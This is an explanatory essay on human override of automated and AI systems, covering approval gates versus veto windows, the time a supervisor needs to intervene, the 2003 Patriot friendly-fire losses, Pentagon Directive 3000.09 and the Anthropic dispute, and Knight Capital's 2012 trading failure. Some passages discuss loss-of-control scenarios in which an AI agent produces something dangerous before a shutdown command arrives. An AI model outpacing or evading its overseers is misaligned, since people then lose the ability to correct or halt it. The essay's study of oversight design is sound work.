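# Human override without automated steering: where intervention in an AI system ends and control begins

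## What it means to let a person intervene but not to automate the steering

In human override without automated steering, an automated system runs by itself and a person outside it may stop or correct what it does, but no program gives it new directions on that person's behalf. For example, an online shop might use three AI models to handle refund requests. The first drafts a reply to the customer and proposes a sum. The second checks the draft against the shop's refund policy and returns it if it finds a mistake. The third emails the customer and pays the refund. A human supervisor follows the models' messages on a screen. She may pause the whole operation, veto a single refund, or edit a reply before it is sent, but if she does nothing, the refunds go out.

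The three models form an automated loop, in which programs repeatedly observe, decide and act without waiting for a person. The acting model is what the industry calls an agent, an AI model that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a browser, a code runner or a payment system. The supervisor intervenes when she changes what the loop would otherwise have done. An intervention that stops, vetoes or replaces one particular action, such as blocking a £400 refund, is an override. Steering goes further and gives the loop a new direction, such as a different goal, instruction or setting. For example, the supervisor might tell the drafting model to offer vouchers instead of cash from now on.

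Although the shop is imaginary, its layout is ordinary. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes agent systems that combine planning, executing and evaluating models, and that produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them.

### Two readings of the phrase

"Human override without automated steering" describes a design and is not an established term. Engineers and lawyers discuss parts of it under other names, such as human oversight and supervisory control. The phrase has two readings, and a system can satisfy one but not the other.

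On one reading, not automating the steering means that no program redirects the loop in the person's name. The critic in the refund shop changes drafts all day without breaching the design, because it belongs to the loop and does not stand in for anyone. The shop would breach the design by installing a fourth program that made the supervisor's edits for her, based on a guess about what she would want. Such a program is easy to install. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents around language models, describes the points in a loop where a person can approve, reject, correct or redirect an action. It also describes "hooks", which let an operator attach a script or an automatic check to events in the same loop. A hook and a person can produce exactly the same intervention, so someone who looks only at the corrected refund cannot tell which of them corrected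 it.

On the other reading, the person's interventions do not become standing rules. Suppose the supervisor vetoes three refunds for headphones on a Monday because all three customers gave the same address. A program that learns from her vetoes might infer that headphones do not qualify for refunds and refuse the next such request on Tuesday, though nobody at the shop decided on that rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for developers, suggests something similar for approvals. It advises developers to track what users approve and, if they always approve a certain type of action, to consider no longer requiring approval for it. This would spare people many pointless clicks, but it would also turn a habit of clicking yes into a permission, even if the user clicked yes only because she had stopped reading.

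The ban on standing rules can be read more or less strictly. Suppose the supervisor looks back over her week, concludes that the refund policy is too generous, and rewrites it. The new rule persists, but she made it knowingly. A strict reading forbids even this while the system is in use, whereas a looser one forbids only the automatic conversion of single interventions into policy. The looser reading is more workable because of when oversight takes place.

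The design does not guarantee control on either reading, meaning the power to reliably determine what the system does. Control requires information, time and effective means as well as authority. The supervisor has three takeover buttons, but Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of agents in software and robotics, warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

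### A gate or a switch

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person "in" the loop from one "on" it by what the output depends on, rather than by the usual picture of where the supervisor stands. A person is in the loop if the process cannot effectively produce an output without her contribution. She is on the loop if the process produces outputs by default and she can intervene to prevent, modify or override an output, or to change the process itself. The default is what happens when nobody outside the process intervenes. Baum and Laux compare the in-the-loop role, which is necessary, to a gate, and the on-the-loop role, which is corrective, to a switch.

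The test is whether the system still produces any output when the person is removed. It sorts automated systems differently from the older, more familiar ten-level scale published in 2000 by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who studied how people work with machines. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. At level 5 the computer suggests an action and "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". On the scale, these two levels differ by one step in machine authority. Baum and Laux argue that the person's causal role changes in kind between them, because level 5 is an approval gate, where nothing happens until someone says yes, and level 6 is a veto window, where the action goes ahead unless someone says no in time.

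An approval gate and a veto window give the supervisor the same authority over every refund, but if she doesn't respond, the gate holds the payment and the veto window lets it through. Suppose the refund loop proposes a payment every two seconds and she leaves her desk for an hour. Under the approval gate, she returns to 1,800 waiting proposals and no completed payments. Under a 30-second veto window, she returns to 1,785 completed payments and can still stop the last 15.

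A gate is not always the safer choice. It can delay an action that should go ahead, while a veto window can let through one that should be stopped, so the better default depends on which mistake does more harm. A late refund annoys a customer, but waiting for a signature could be dangerous when a program has to shut a valve because pressure is rising.

The label on the screen also doesn't reliably show which arrangement a company has. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* advises developers to plan for a user who does not answer an approval request within a set number of minutes. The agent may ask again, proceed with a safe default, or abort. An approval request that ends in an abort is still a gate, but if the "safe default" is to carry out the action, the developer has built a veto window labeled as approval.

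The supervisor in the refund shop is on the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, but most people in the industry would call her the "human in the loop". Mitchell and colleagues trace the broad use of that phrase to three sources. Aviation contributed the idea of a user who must prevent unintended harm. The debate over autonomous weapons added a person who authorises consequential actions, and machine learning added people whose responses are used to train the model. Applied to the supervisor, the phrase wrongly suggests that she consented to each refund. Because of its use in machine learning, it also suggests that her corrections will feed back into the models, which the ban on standing rules excludes.

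The confusion is likely to grow, because practice is moving from one role to the other. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study with practitioners, found near-universal agreement that a human in the loop is the current default, but a shift to people on the loop is widely expected. One interviewee in the energy industry expected to release the human gradually as confidence in a system grows. Defence surveillance was an exception, since national law there requires human responsibility for lethal decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) goes further, claiming that approving each action is inherently impossible once an agent plans and acts across a long task. This is too strong. A company can require approval for every step, but the agent will then work only as fast as the person approving, and the company will lose the speed it bought the agent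 for.

Real systems often mix the two roles. Suppose the shop requires the supervisor's approval only for refunds above £200. Refund handling as a whole then fits neither definition. Some outputs appear without her, so she is not necessary, and others never appear by default, so she is not purely corrective. Baum and Laux deal with such cases by dividing the process. In their example, a car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless the driver objects. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. The driver is too slow to be either during emergency braking, but being allowed to adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand still gives the driver some influence. However, the answer then depends on who divides the process. A company that wants to report a human in the loop can name the part of its process where it has one, so it is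 more useful to ask which actions the person's consent covers.

A supervisor in the corrective role can also become a necessary cause of a particular outcome, which bears on her responsibility. If the drafting model proposes a £40 refund and she changes it to £60, the customer would not have received £60 without her. Baum and Laux therefore separate a person's role in the process from her role in a particular outcome. Someone at a gate is a necessary cause of everything that comes out, while someone on the loop is a necessary cause only of the outcomes her interventions shaped. The other refunds that afternoon are still what the loop produces by default.

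If the refunds she looked at and let pass needed her sign-off to take effect, she was at a gate, however routinely she clicked. If they didn't, her watching made no causal difference to those payments. Baum and Laux still see value in the watching, because she would have vetoed a faulty refund, and much of good oversight is attention that ends in no action. But they require more of a human overseer than a position in the process. The overseer must be systematically prepared, able to monitor consciously and able to intervene in a way that substantially reduces risk, though they admit that no ground truth exists for "safe enough". A person who approves everything without judgment is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. This distinction matters legally because Article 14 of the EU AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, are worded around different roles.

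### During, after and before

A person on the loop can correct an AI system before, during or after operation. Baum and Laux call these modes anticipatory, synchronous and asynchronous.

During operation, the supervisor watches refunds as they come up and can step in at once. After operation, she reads the logs at the end of the day or week, and her changes affect only later refunds. The difference is whether she can act on an output before it takes effect, not how much time has passed. If the shop held all payments until Friday and she reviewed them on Thursday, she could still stop any of them, and Baum and Laux would class that as synchronous oversight with a delay. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* has a middle tier of actions, including sending an email, that the agent carries out at once while notifying the user, who can then undo them. Undoing an email does not help much if a customer has already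 read its promise of £60.

Before operation, a person sets limits on the loop, such as a maximum refund, a list of products, or conditions under which the models must hand over to her. Designers also set limits in advance, so Baum and Laux add requirements to keep this mode from covering all of engineering. The person must be shaping a live process for a particular use, and must be able to inspect the results and revise the limits. If nobody can revisit a choice, it counts as design. Of the three modes, only intervention during operation can make a person a cause of one specific outcome, while the other two act on the process.

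A strict ban on standing rules runs into trouble when people review an AI system's work after the fact. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, spent three months with eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant in a university statistics course. The assistant talked with 159 students. Each week the tutors read anonymised conversation logs and wrote feedback on at least five conversations. That feedback could have gone straight back into the model, but the lecturer first wanted to establish how good it was and how it might change the assistant, so the tutors' collective feedback went into the model only once. The tutors disliked being unable to see the effect of their work, and a redesigned interface did not remove their uncertainty about whether it mattered. Eight tutors on one course are weak evidence about overseers in general, but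 the difficulty does not depend on their number, because review after the fact can only change what comes later, and it changes nothing if none of its findings may persist.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) offers a further argument for letting some corrections persist. They start from Sheridan's account of what a supervisor of automation does: plan the task, teach it to the machine, monitor, intervene, and learn for the next time. They argue that monitoring breaks down with agents, since close watching defeats the purpose of delegation and loose watching misses harm that builds up over many small steps. In their example, an AI secretary manages a research leader's calendar. Each refusal has a good local reason, such as a slot already taken, and none deserves a veto on its own. But over a week the refusals fall mostly on students, who tend to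 ask at short notice, and the research leader, who takes mentoring seriously, would never have wanted that.

The proposed remedy is for the person to write down purposes, limits, considerations and triggers for handing back control, then let the agent run, inspect the record, and revise the document for the next round. The person can still intervene live at the triggers the document sets. This remedy breaks the strict ban on standing rules, because the inspection is meant to produce better ones. It fits the looser version, because a person reads the record and writes the revision. If a program read the record of the person's interventions and wrote the revision, the steering would be automatic. The AI secretary case is a thought experiment, so it cannot show how often such patterns arise, but it does identify something that a person vetoing single actions would miss, however quickly they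 acted.

### Four questions for any case

Systems as different as a missile battery and a coding assistant can be compared if the same four questions go to each.

The first question to settle is what happens if the person does nothing, because a description of the person's powers usually leaves this open. The answer identifies the default and whether the person is a gate or a switch.

An intervention can stop the loop or give it a new direction. New instructions change the refund models' goals, but a pause does not. Stopping also demands less of the person, who only has to suspect that something is wrong, while redirecting well requires an idea of what would be right.

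**Does the intervention end with the act or persist as a rule?** *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, makes a similar distinction between real-time oversight, which halts, modifies or overrides single outputs, and systemic oversight, which recalibrates, redesigns or retrains the system. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for one patient is exercising real-time oversight, while a designer who retrains the system after watching it drift is exercising systemic oversight. With language models, a one-time correction can easily become a lasting one by accident. Zhu and Cai cite earlier research in which an agent used stored written feedback on its failures to do better on later attempts, with no change to the underlying model. If the refund models keep a memory of past cases, an edit that the supervisor meant for one customer may influence the next hundred.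 Whether an intervention persists therefore depends on what the system stores as well as on what she intended.

An intervention can come from a person or a program. Many systems include a classifier, a model that judges whether another model's proposed action may go ahead. A classifier that blocks a payment intervenes in the ordinary sense of the word, even though no human was involved in that particular block.

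Here are six things that could happen in the refund shop, all of them against the same default, which is that refunds go out.

| What happens | Stop or new direction? | Ends or persists? | Person or program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor pauses all three models | Stop | Lasts until she resumes | Person |
| She vetoes one refund | Stop | Ends | Person |
| She edits one reply | Replaces one output | Ends, unless the models remember it | Person |
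| She rewrites the drafting model's instructions | New direction | Persists | Person |
| Software blocks refunds above a cap that she set | Stop | Persists | Program, applying her rule |
| Software rewrites the instructions to match her past vetoes | New direction | Persists | Program |

Only the last row describes automated steering. The row above it is the most likely to cause argument, because a program acts there without asking her. But she chose the cap and can change it, and the program can only stop a payment. The design forbids automated steering but allows automatic stops, which are important when events move faster than a person can follow.

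### Whether the person is in time

A veto that arrives after the damage is worth little. For an override to be useful, the person has to get through several steps before the harm occurs:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time to harm

Both times start when the person could first have noticed the fault. Suppose a faulty update makes the refund models pay customers who never bought anything. The supervisor needs 15 seconds to notice the odd payments, 20 to understand that they are errors and 5 to find and press the pause button, 40 seconds in all. The loop acts every 2 seconds, so by the time she stops it, it has made 20 refunds of £30 and the shop has lost £600. Although the button worked and she was quick, she could not have prevented the first bad payment, because its time to harm was only 2 seconds.

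*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how safeguards fail, sets out nearly the same sequence as detect, understand, decide and intervene, and adds that a late stop may prevent further damage but leave earlier consequences in place. It also notes that the steps can overlap and that intervention need not wait for a complete explanation. In the shop, the supervisor could pause on suspicion after 20 seconds and work out the cause afterwards, which would halve the loss. She could not shorten an edit this way, because she has to know the correct sum before she can type it. People are slowest at the interventions that redirect a loop, and those are the ones a company will be most tempted to automate.

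Process engineers have long worked with this condition. *Can Your Operators Respond Quickly Enough to Safety Alarms?*, a conference paper from the chemical industry, holds that a plant must define both the action it requires of an operator and the response time. It reports that a disproportionate share of process safety incidents occurred where the required action did not happen as planned or came too late. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) for its inspectors, covers safety alarms at hazardous sites where an operator, not a machine, has to respond. It divides these alarms into two classes. Those in the lower class reduce the risk of an accident by a factor of ten at most, which corresponds to failing at least one time in ten when needed. A plant that relies on an alarm and an operator for a greater reduction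 has to meet the stricter standard for safety instrumented systems. Companies that rely on a person to intervene in an AI agent's actions seldom state any comparable figure.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies the time condition to coding agents used inside the companies that develop them. It counts control as lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. In one scenario, a command to shut down an agent arrives after the agent has already produced something dangerous. Every component may have worked, but the company took too long to decide after the safety team recognised the need to act, or the warning sat in a queue. The analysis uses public documents and a generic company, so it identifies possible failures but does not measure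 how often they happen. It also compares a published monitoring delay of 30 minutes with the speed at which agents act; a loop like the one in the shop would take 900 actions in that time.

A designer can fix a failed time condition by shortening the response or lengthening the time to harm. Better alarms shorten the response. To lengthen the time to harm, the shop could hold every payment for a minute before the money leaves, which would raise it from 2 seconds to 60 and let a 40-second response succeed. The shop could also let software halt all payments when their number jumps, so that the first stop does not depend on the supervisor.

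Holding payments gives the supervisor time to stop any refund she examines, but she cannot examine them all. At 40 seconds per refund, she can check 90 an hour, while the loop produces 1,800, so she can check only one in twenty. Lengthening the delay to an hour or a day would not change that fraction. The shop would have to slow the loop twentyfold, hire nineteen more supervisors, or have something choose which refunds she sees. The obvious candidate is the critic model, but then what she sees would depend on one of the models she is there to check. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same weakness in agent systems generally, where the interaction between planning, executing and evaluating models can obscure critical information before anyone sees an output.

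*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a proposal for supervising the most advanced AI, concludes that letting a system run faster than people can respond is itself a decision that gives away control, and classes it with the decisions that nobody can undo. That is too strong for the refund shop, which can ask for its £600 back and may well get most of it. It is a fair description of a loop whose first wrong action cannot be undone, because a person could have decided something only before the loop started.

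## Patriot missile crews in 2003: a veto over a system that could fire by default

The Patriot is a US Army missile system that shoots down aircraft and other missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units destroyed two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three people on board. The crews had the authority to prevent both launches, but their ability to use it depended on how the system was set and what they could find out in a very short time.

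### From radar contact to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, up to eight launchers and a truck-mounted control station where the crew sits. *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter from a US Army field manual, describes how they work together. The radar searches the sky and follows whatever it detects. It sends each track, the record of one object's movement, to a computer in the control station. The computer assesses the object as unknown, friendly or hostile. If it assesses the object as hostile, it can send a launch command to a launcher. The radar then guides the missile close to the target, where the missile's own seeker takes over. A battalion command post, run by a tactical director and an assistant, coordinates several batteries.

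The computer classifies an object mainly by how it flies. It also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery sends a coded radio signal and equipment on a friendly aircraft answers. An object that flies like a missile and doesn't answer looks hostile.

Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who has worked with Army air defence for more than 35 years, describes two operating modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it (an approval gate), while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it (a veto window). The operator can also abort a missile in flight, but Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode is that it is nearly all-or-none, with few points at which a person can influence an engagement.

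The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely, and when the Army first fielded it in 1984, its guidance was not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scud missiles, and the apparent success led the Army to trust the mode. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, describe the Patriot's engagements of ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars as "fully automatic, operator-monitored".

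### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, Tornado ZG710 was returning from a mission over Iraq to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, reports that as the pilot began to descend, at about 18,000 feet, the aircraft's flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew, who had been watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They interrogated the track, got no reply and launched a missile, which killed both airmen instantly.

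The inquiry found that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, which the cockpit instruments may not have shown. The Patriot battery's encrypted IFF equipment was working, but its crew had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although they could have helped only if the Tornado's unencrypted mode was still working.

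The crew also had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that it was in automatic mode. The inquiry thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had had a fuller picture of the airspace.

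The sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of how the Army handled human factors in the system, gives less than 10 seconds. They may be counting from different moments, but only the longer estimate leaves enough time for a radio call.

On either figure, the crew did not need to work out what the object was. The inquiry concluded that if they had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. A supervisor in the refund shop who is unsure can pause the payments with little harm, but a Patriot crew that waits may be killed if the missile is real. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats, with little on Iraq's weapons or on recognising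 false alarms. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story, the command's investigators concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

It is less clear whether the crew had to approve the launch (a gate) or could only stop it (a veto). According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, which suggests that someone had to act, but Hawley attributes both losses to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The difference may have mattered little that night, because a crew trained to trust the computer and fire early will approve a launch almost as reliably as an automatic system fires without approval.

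### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any further launch. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so that by default nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready.

| Operating mode | Launchers | If nobody does anything |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Ready | No launch |
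| Automatic | Standby | No launch |
| Automatic | Ready | Launch |

On 2 April, two F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier from the area of Karbala in central Iraq. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that the system misidentified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But he either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and his order moved them from the second row of the table to the third. The first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found one of the F/A-18s. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

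Central Command's investigation gives a different account of the order. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) reported that one battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the command post, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also saw a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. Each report made the other crews more confident, and the command post ordered two missiles launched. Agreement between radars is poor evidence if they are all picking up the same interference, but the operators had no quick way to tell whether they were.

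In Central Command's account, the tactical director agreed to a launch because his information was wrong, a problem that better identification would help prevent. In Hawley's account, he never agreed to a launch, and the approval step itself was faulty because an order that sounded like preparation counted as consent to fire. The standby arrangement gave the director a real power to prevent a launch, but he could not use it properly without knowing what mode the batteries were in.

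The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, described the Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. But Iraq fired few missiles. In 30 days, the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged.

Such a ratio makes even a very accurate classifier dangerous. There were two mistaken engagements in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500, but these made up 18% of the 11 engagements that American Patriot units carried out in the whole campaign. A crew member who had watched the system handle thousands of friendly flights correctly had good reason to trust it in general, but much less reason to trust it when it reported a missile.

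### What changed afterwards

The largest change was that the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. From then on, the default was not to launch, and a battery could engage only when the Air Force specifically authorised it. Hawley objects that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to get permission, and that the decision in effect took the Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so the new arrangement went untested during the war. The restriction was still in place when he wrote in 2017.

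The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control of the system's major actions, safe return corridors for aircraft, and repairs to the encrypted IFF, which had performed poorly in exercises before the war. The British inquiry led to recommendations for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. These measures reduce the number of false alarms that reach a crew, so the crew has to rely on its veto less often.

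The Army accepted that two people in a van were no longer enough, so it rewrote the software and tried out a larger battalion team, the Fire Coordination Center, to take over firing decisions. It also taught crews to question the computer's classifications. The results were mixed. In a 2006 operational test of the new software, Hawley's team still saw frequent friendly-fire errors and the conditions that lead to them. Training had new content but was not much longer, and the Army still moved people out of crew positions before they became proficient.

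In 2003, if the crew did nothing, the Patriot held fire in semi-automatic mode but fired in automatic mode if its launchers were ready. Almost all of the crew's interventions were stops, such as halting an engagement or aborting a missile, while a program classified targets and, in automatic mode, fired. People elsewhere directed the system by writing the classification criteria and the rules of engagement. A veto applied only to the engagement it stopped, while the standby order lasted until someone reversed it. Lasting corrections came from people rewriting software and doctrine. No program stood in for the crew or learned from its vetoes, so the Patriot had no automated steering in the sense used here, yet the two aircraft were still lost.

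### Tracking and tracing

The political debate over autonomous weapons produced the demand for "meaningful human control", the principle that humans, not computers, should ultimately remain in control of decisions to use lethal force. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Under the tracking condition, the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, every outcome must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who properly understands the system, both technically and morally. Neither condition specifies that a person must have a button for intervening.

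The people who deployed the Patriot had reasons to destroy incoming missiles and to spare their own aircraft. The system tracked those reasons well against ballistic missiles, but not in the case of the Tornado. Its designers had based the criteria for anti-radiation missiles on the many types available worldwide, so the criteria were broad enough to fit a jet coming in to land. Neither the computer nor the crew received the most important fact, that the aircraft was British. Counting the crew as part of the system does not satisfy the condition, because they depended on the same radar picture and the same unanswered signal. In the case of the F/A-18, according to Hawley, the system was responding to interference.

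Tracing is harder to judge. It looks weak at the consoles. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training by "rote drills", and by Hawley's account the tactical director did not have the batteries' mode in mind when he gave his order. More people understood the problem further up the chain. Operational tests had shown that the Patriot misclassified tracks, but crew training did not include this information. Developers assumed that operators would compensate, and nobody tested that assumption. Hawley had written a paper in 1992 warning about the risks of automation in air defence.

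The system arguably satisfies the tracing condition, which requires only one suitable person anywhere in the chain, because the officials who kept automatic mode despite the test results could qualify. On this reading, those officials had control and the crew did not, regardless of whom an inquiry later blames. The reading also requires that the officials understood the test results, and Hawley's account suggests that many of them did not.

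On this definition, a veto is not enough for meaningful control, and people can improve control without one. The British inquiry wanted narrower criteria based on Iraq's known weapons. These would have made the Patriot track its users' reasons better before any crew operated it. Baum and Laux would call setting such criteria in advance anticipatory oversight.

### The case for a veto and the case against

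The argument for letting the system fire by default is speed. Hawley considers ballistic missile engagements too complex and too short for a person to take part directly. He also points to saturation attacks, in which many missiles arrive together. If a crew needs 10 seconds to approve each launch and twelve missiles arrive within a minute, the crew can approve only six launches, and the other six missiles get through. With a veto, the crew can concentrate on the doubtful tracks instead. The record in 2003 gives this argument some support. The Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably so. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

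Approval gates also fail. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, recounts how the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The captain decided to fire four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar. The ship's Aegis combat system worked as designed and showed the airliner climbing, but the crew believed it was descending, and the captain acted on that belief. Something similar happened in December 2024, when the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea and hit one, whose crew ejected. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the Navy's investigators blamed miscommunication and oversights, and found that the commanding officer had a poor grasp of what was happening around the ship.

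The case against a veto is that operators may be unable to use it in practice. *Meaning-less Human Control* lists several short-range air defence systems that reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode, and questions whether anyone could deliberate and abort in that time. It adds that each upgrade gives the operator less to do but makes the job harder, because the operator must still catch rare mistakes with little involvement in what led up to them. Hawley, who supports automation against mass attacks, largely agrees about the operator. In his experience, officials have treated the requirement for "positive human control" as met by little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

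Speed is a strong argument for automatic fire against ballistic missiles but a weak one against almost any other flying target. It therefore seems sensible for an army to allow automatic fire at ballistic missiles and require approval for other targets. This rule would not have saved the F/A-18, however, which was shot down in an engagement that the system had classified as one against a ballistic missile. Because the rule depends on correct classification, it also requires a check from a source other than the battery's own radar, and few enough friendly aircraft in the area.

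### Directive 3000.09 and the dispute with Anthropic

American policy does not require a person to approve each shot. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 rule on autonomy in weapons, revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator can override, such as a Patriot in automatic mode.

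The directive also requires realistic testing, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and clear feedback on the system's status. The last two address what went wrong on 2 April, when an officer did not have in mind which mode his own batteries were in. The directive defines operator-supervised weapons as ones whose operator can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. This matches the time condition from the previous section, though the directive does not set a number of seconds.

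The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts some supervised systems, including those that defend manned bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target objects and not people. The exemption follows the argument from speed and has the same weakness, because a system meant to target only missiles can still kill people if its computer mistakes an occupied aircraft for a missile.

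In early 2026, a dispute between the US government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised the question of who should set such limits. The Pentagon was already using Claude under terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It wanted terms that allowed any lawful use, but Anthropic refused to drop the two exclusions. In late February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the measures in court.

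Anthropic's argument about weapons mainly concerned reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the best current models were not reliable enough to select and engage targets with no human involved, and that proper safeguards for such weapons did not yet exist. He accepted that the weapons might one day be necessary for national defence. The Pentagon replied that the law and its own policies already governed the use of force, that the military was responsible for using it lawfully, and that a private supplier should not be able to restrict military operations through its contract terms. It also said it had no interest in using AI for weapons that operated without human involvement.

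The Pentagon's last point is less conclusive than it appears, because "human involvement" could mean an approval gate, a few seconds in which to veto, or a commander who switched the system on that morning. A directive also gives a supplier less assurance than a contract, since the department that issued it can revise it. The Patriot record partly supports both sides. Tests had revealed the misclassification problem years before the war and the Army used automatic mode anyway, which supports a supplier that knows its product's faults and wants a binding limit. But commanders in the field put the launchers on standby within ten days of the Tornado's loss, and no supplier could have made that decision for them.

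## Automated trading: Knight Capital, the 2010 flash crash and automatic halts

Financial markets have the longest record of people supervising many fast programs that act on one another. A Patriot crew watched a single system, but a trading firm's staff watch programs that respond within milliseconds to those of hundreds of other firms. No person approves each order, because the price would move before anyone could read it. The programs keep trading until a person or an automatic limit stops them.

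### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, a program called SMARS, filled each incoming "parent" order by sending one or more smaller "child" orders to the exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, investigated the failure and traced it to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

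The old code, Power Peg, sent child orders until a counter showed that they had filled the parent order. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anything switched it back on.

In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for an upcoming New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work. The same flag now started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

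At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, 89 minutes before the market opened, a Knight system began emailing staff about a "Power Peg disabled" error. It sent 97 emails before the opening. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages when they came in.

After trading began at 9:30, the eighth server received 212 small customer orders and kept sending out child orders for them. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were already filled, but SMARS did not receive that information. At the opening, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account for trades that the firm's systems could not match to an order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring screen did not show the limit, raised no automatic alarm and ran late when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff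 could not quickly tell where each one came from.

Knight had no procedure for such an incident. Its technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then started running Power Peg as well.

Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then it had made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

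The staff had all the authority they needed, but using it made the damage worse. They undid the recent update, a reasonable guess because this is a common response when a system malfunctions. It would have worked if the new code had been faulty, but that code was the only thing keeping Power Peg off on seven of the servers. The right repair was to disconnect the eighth server.

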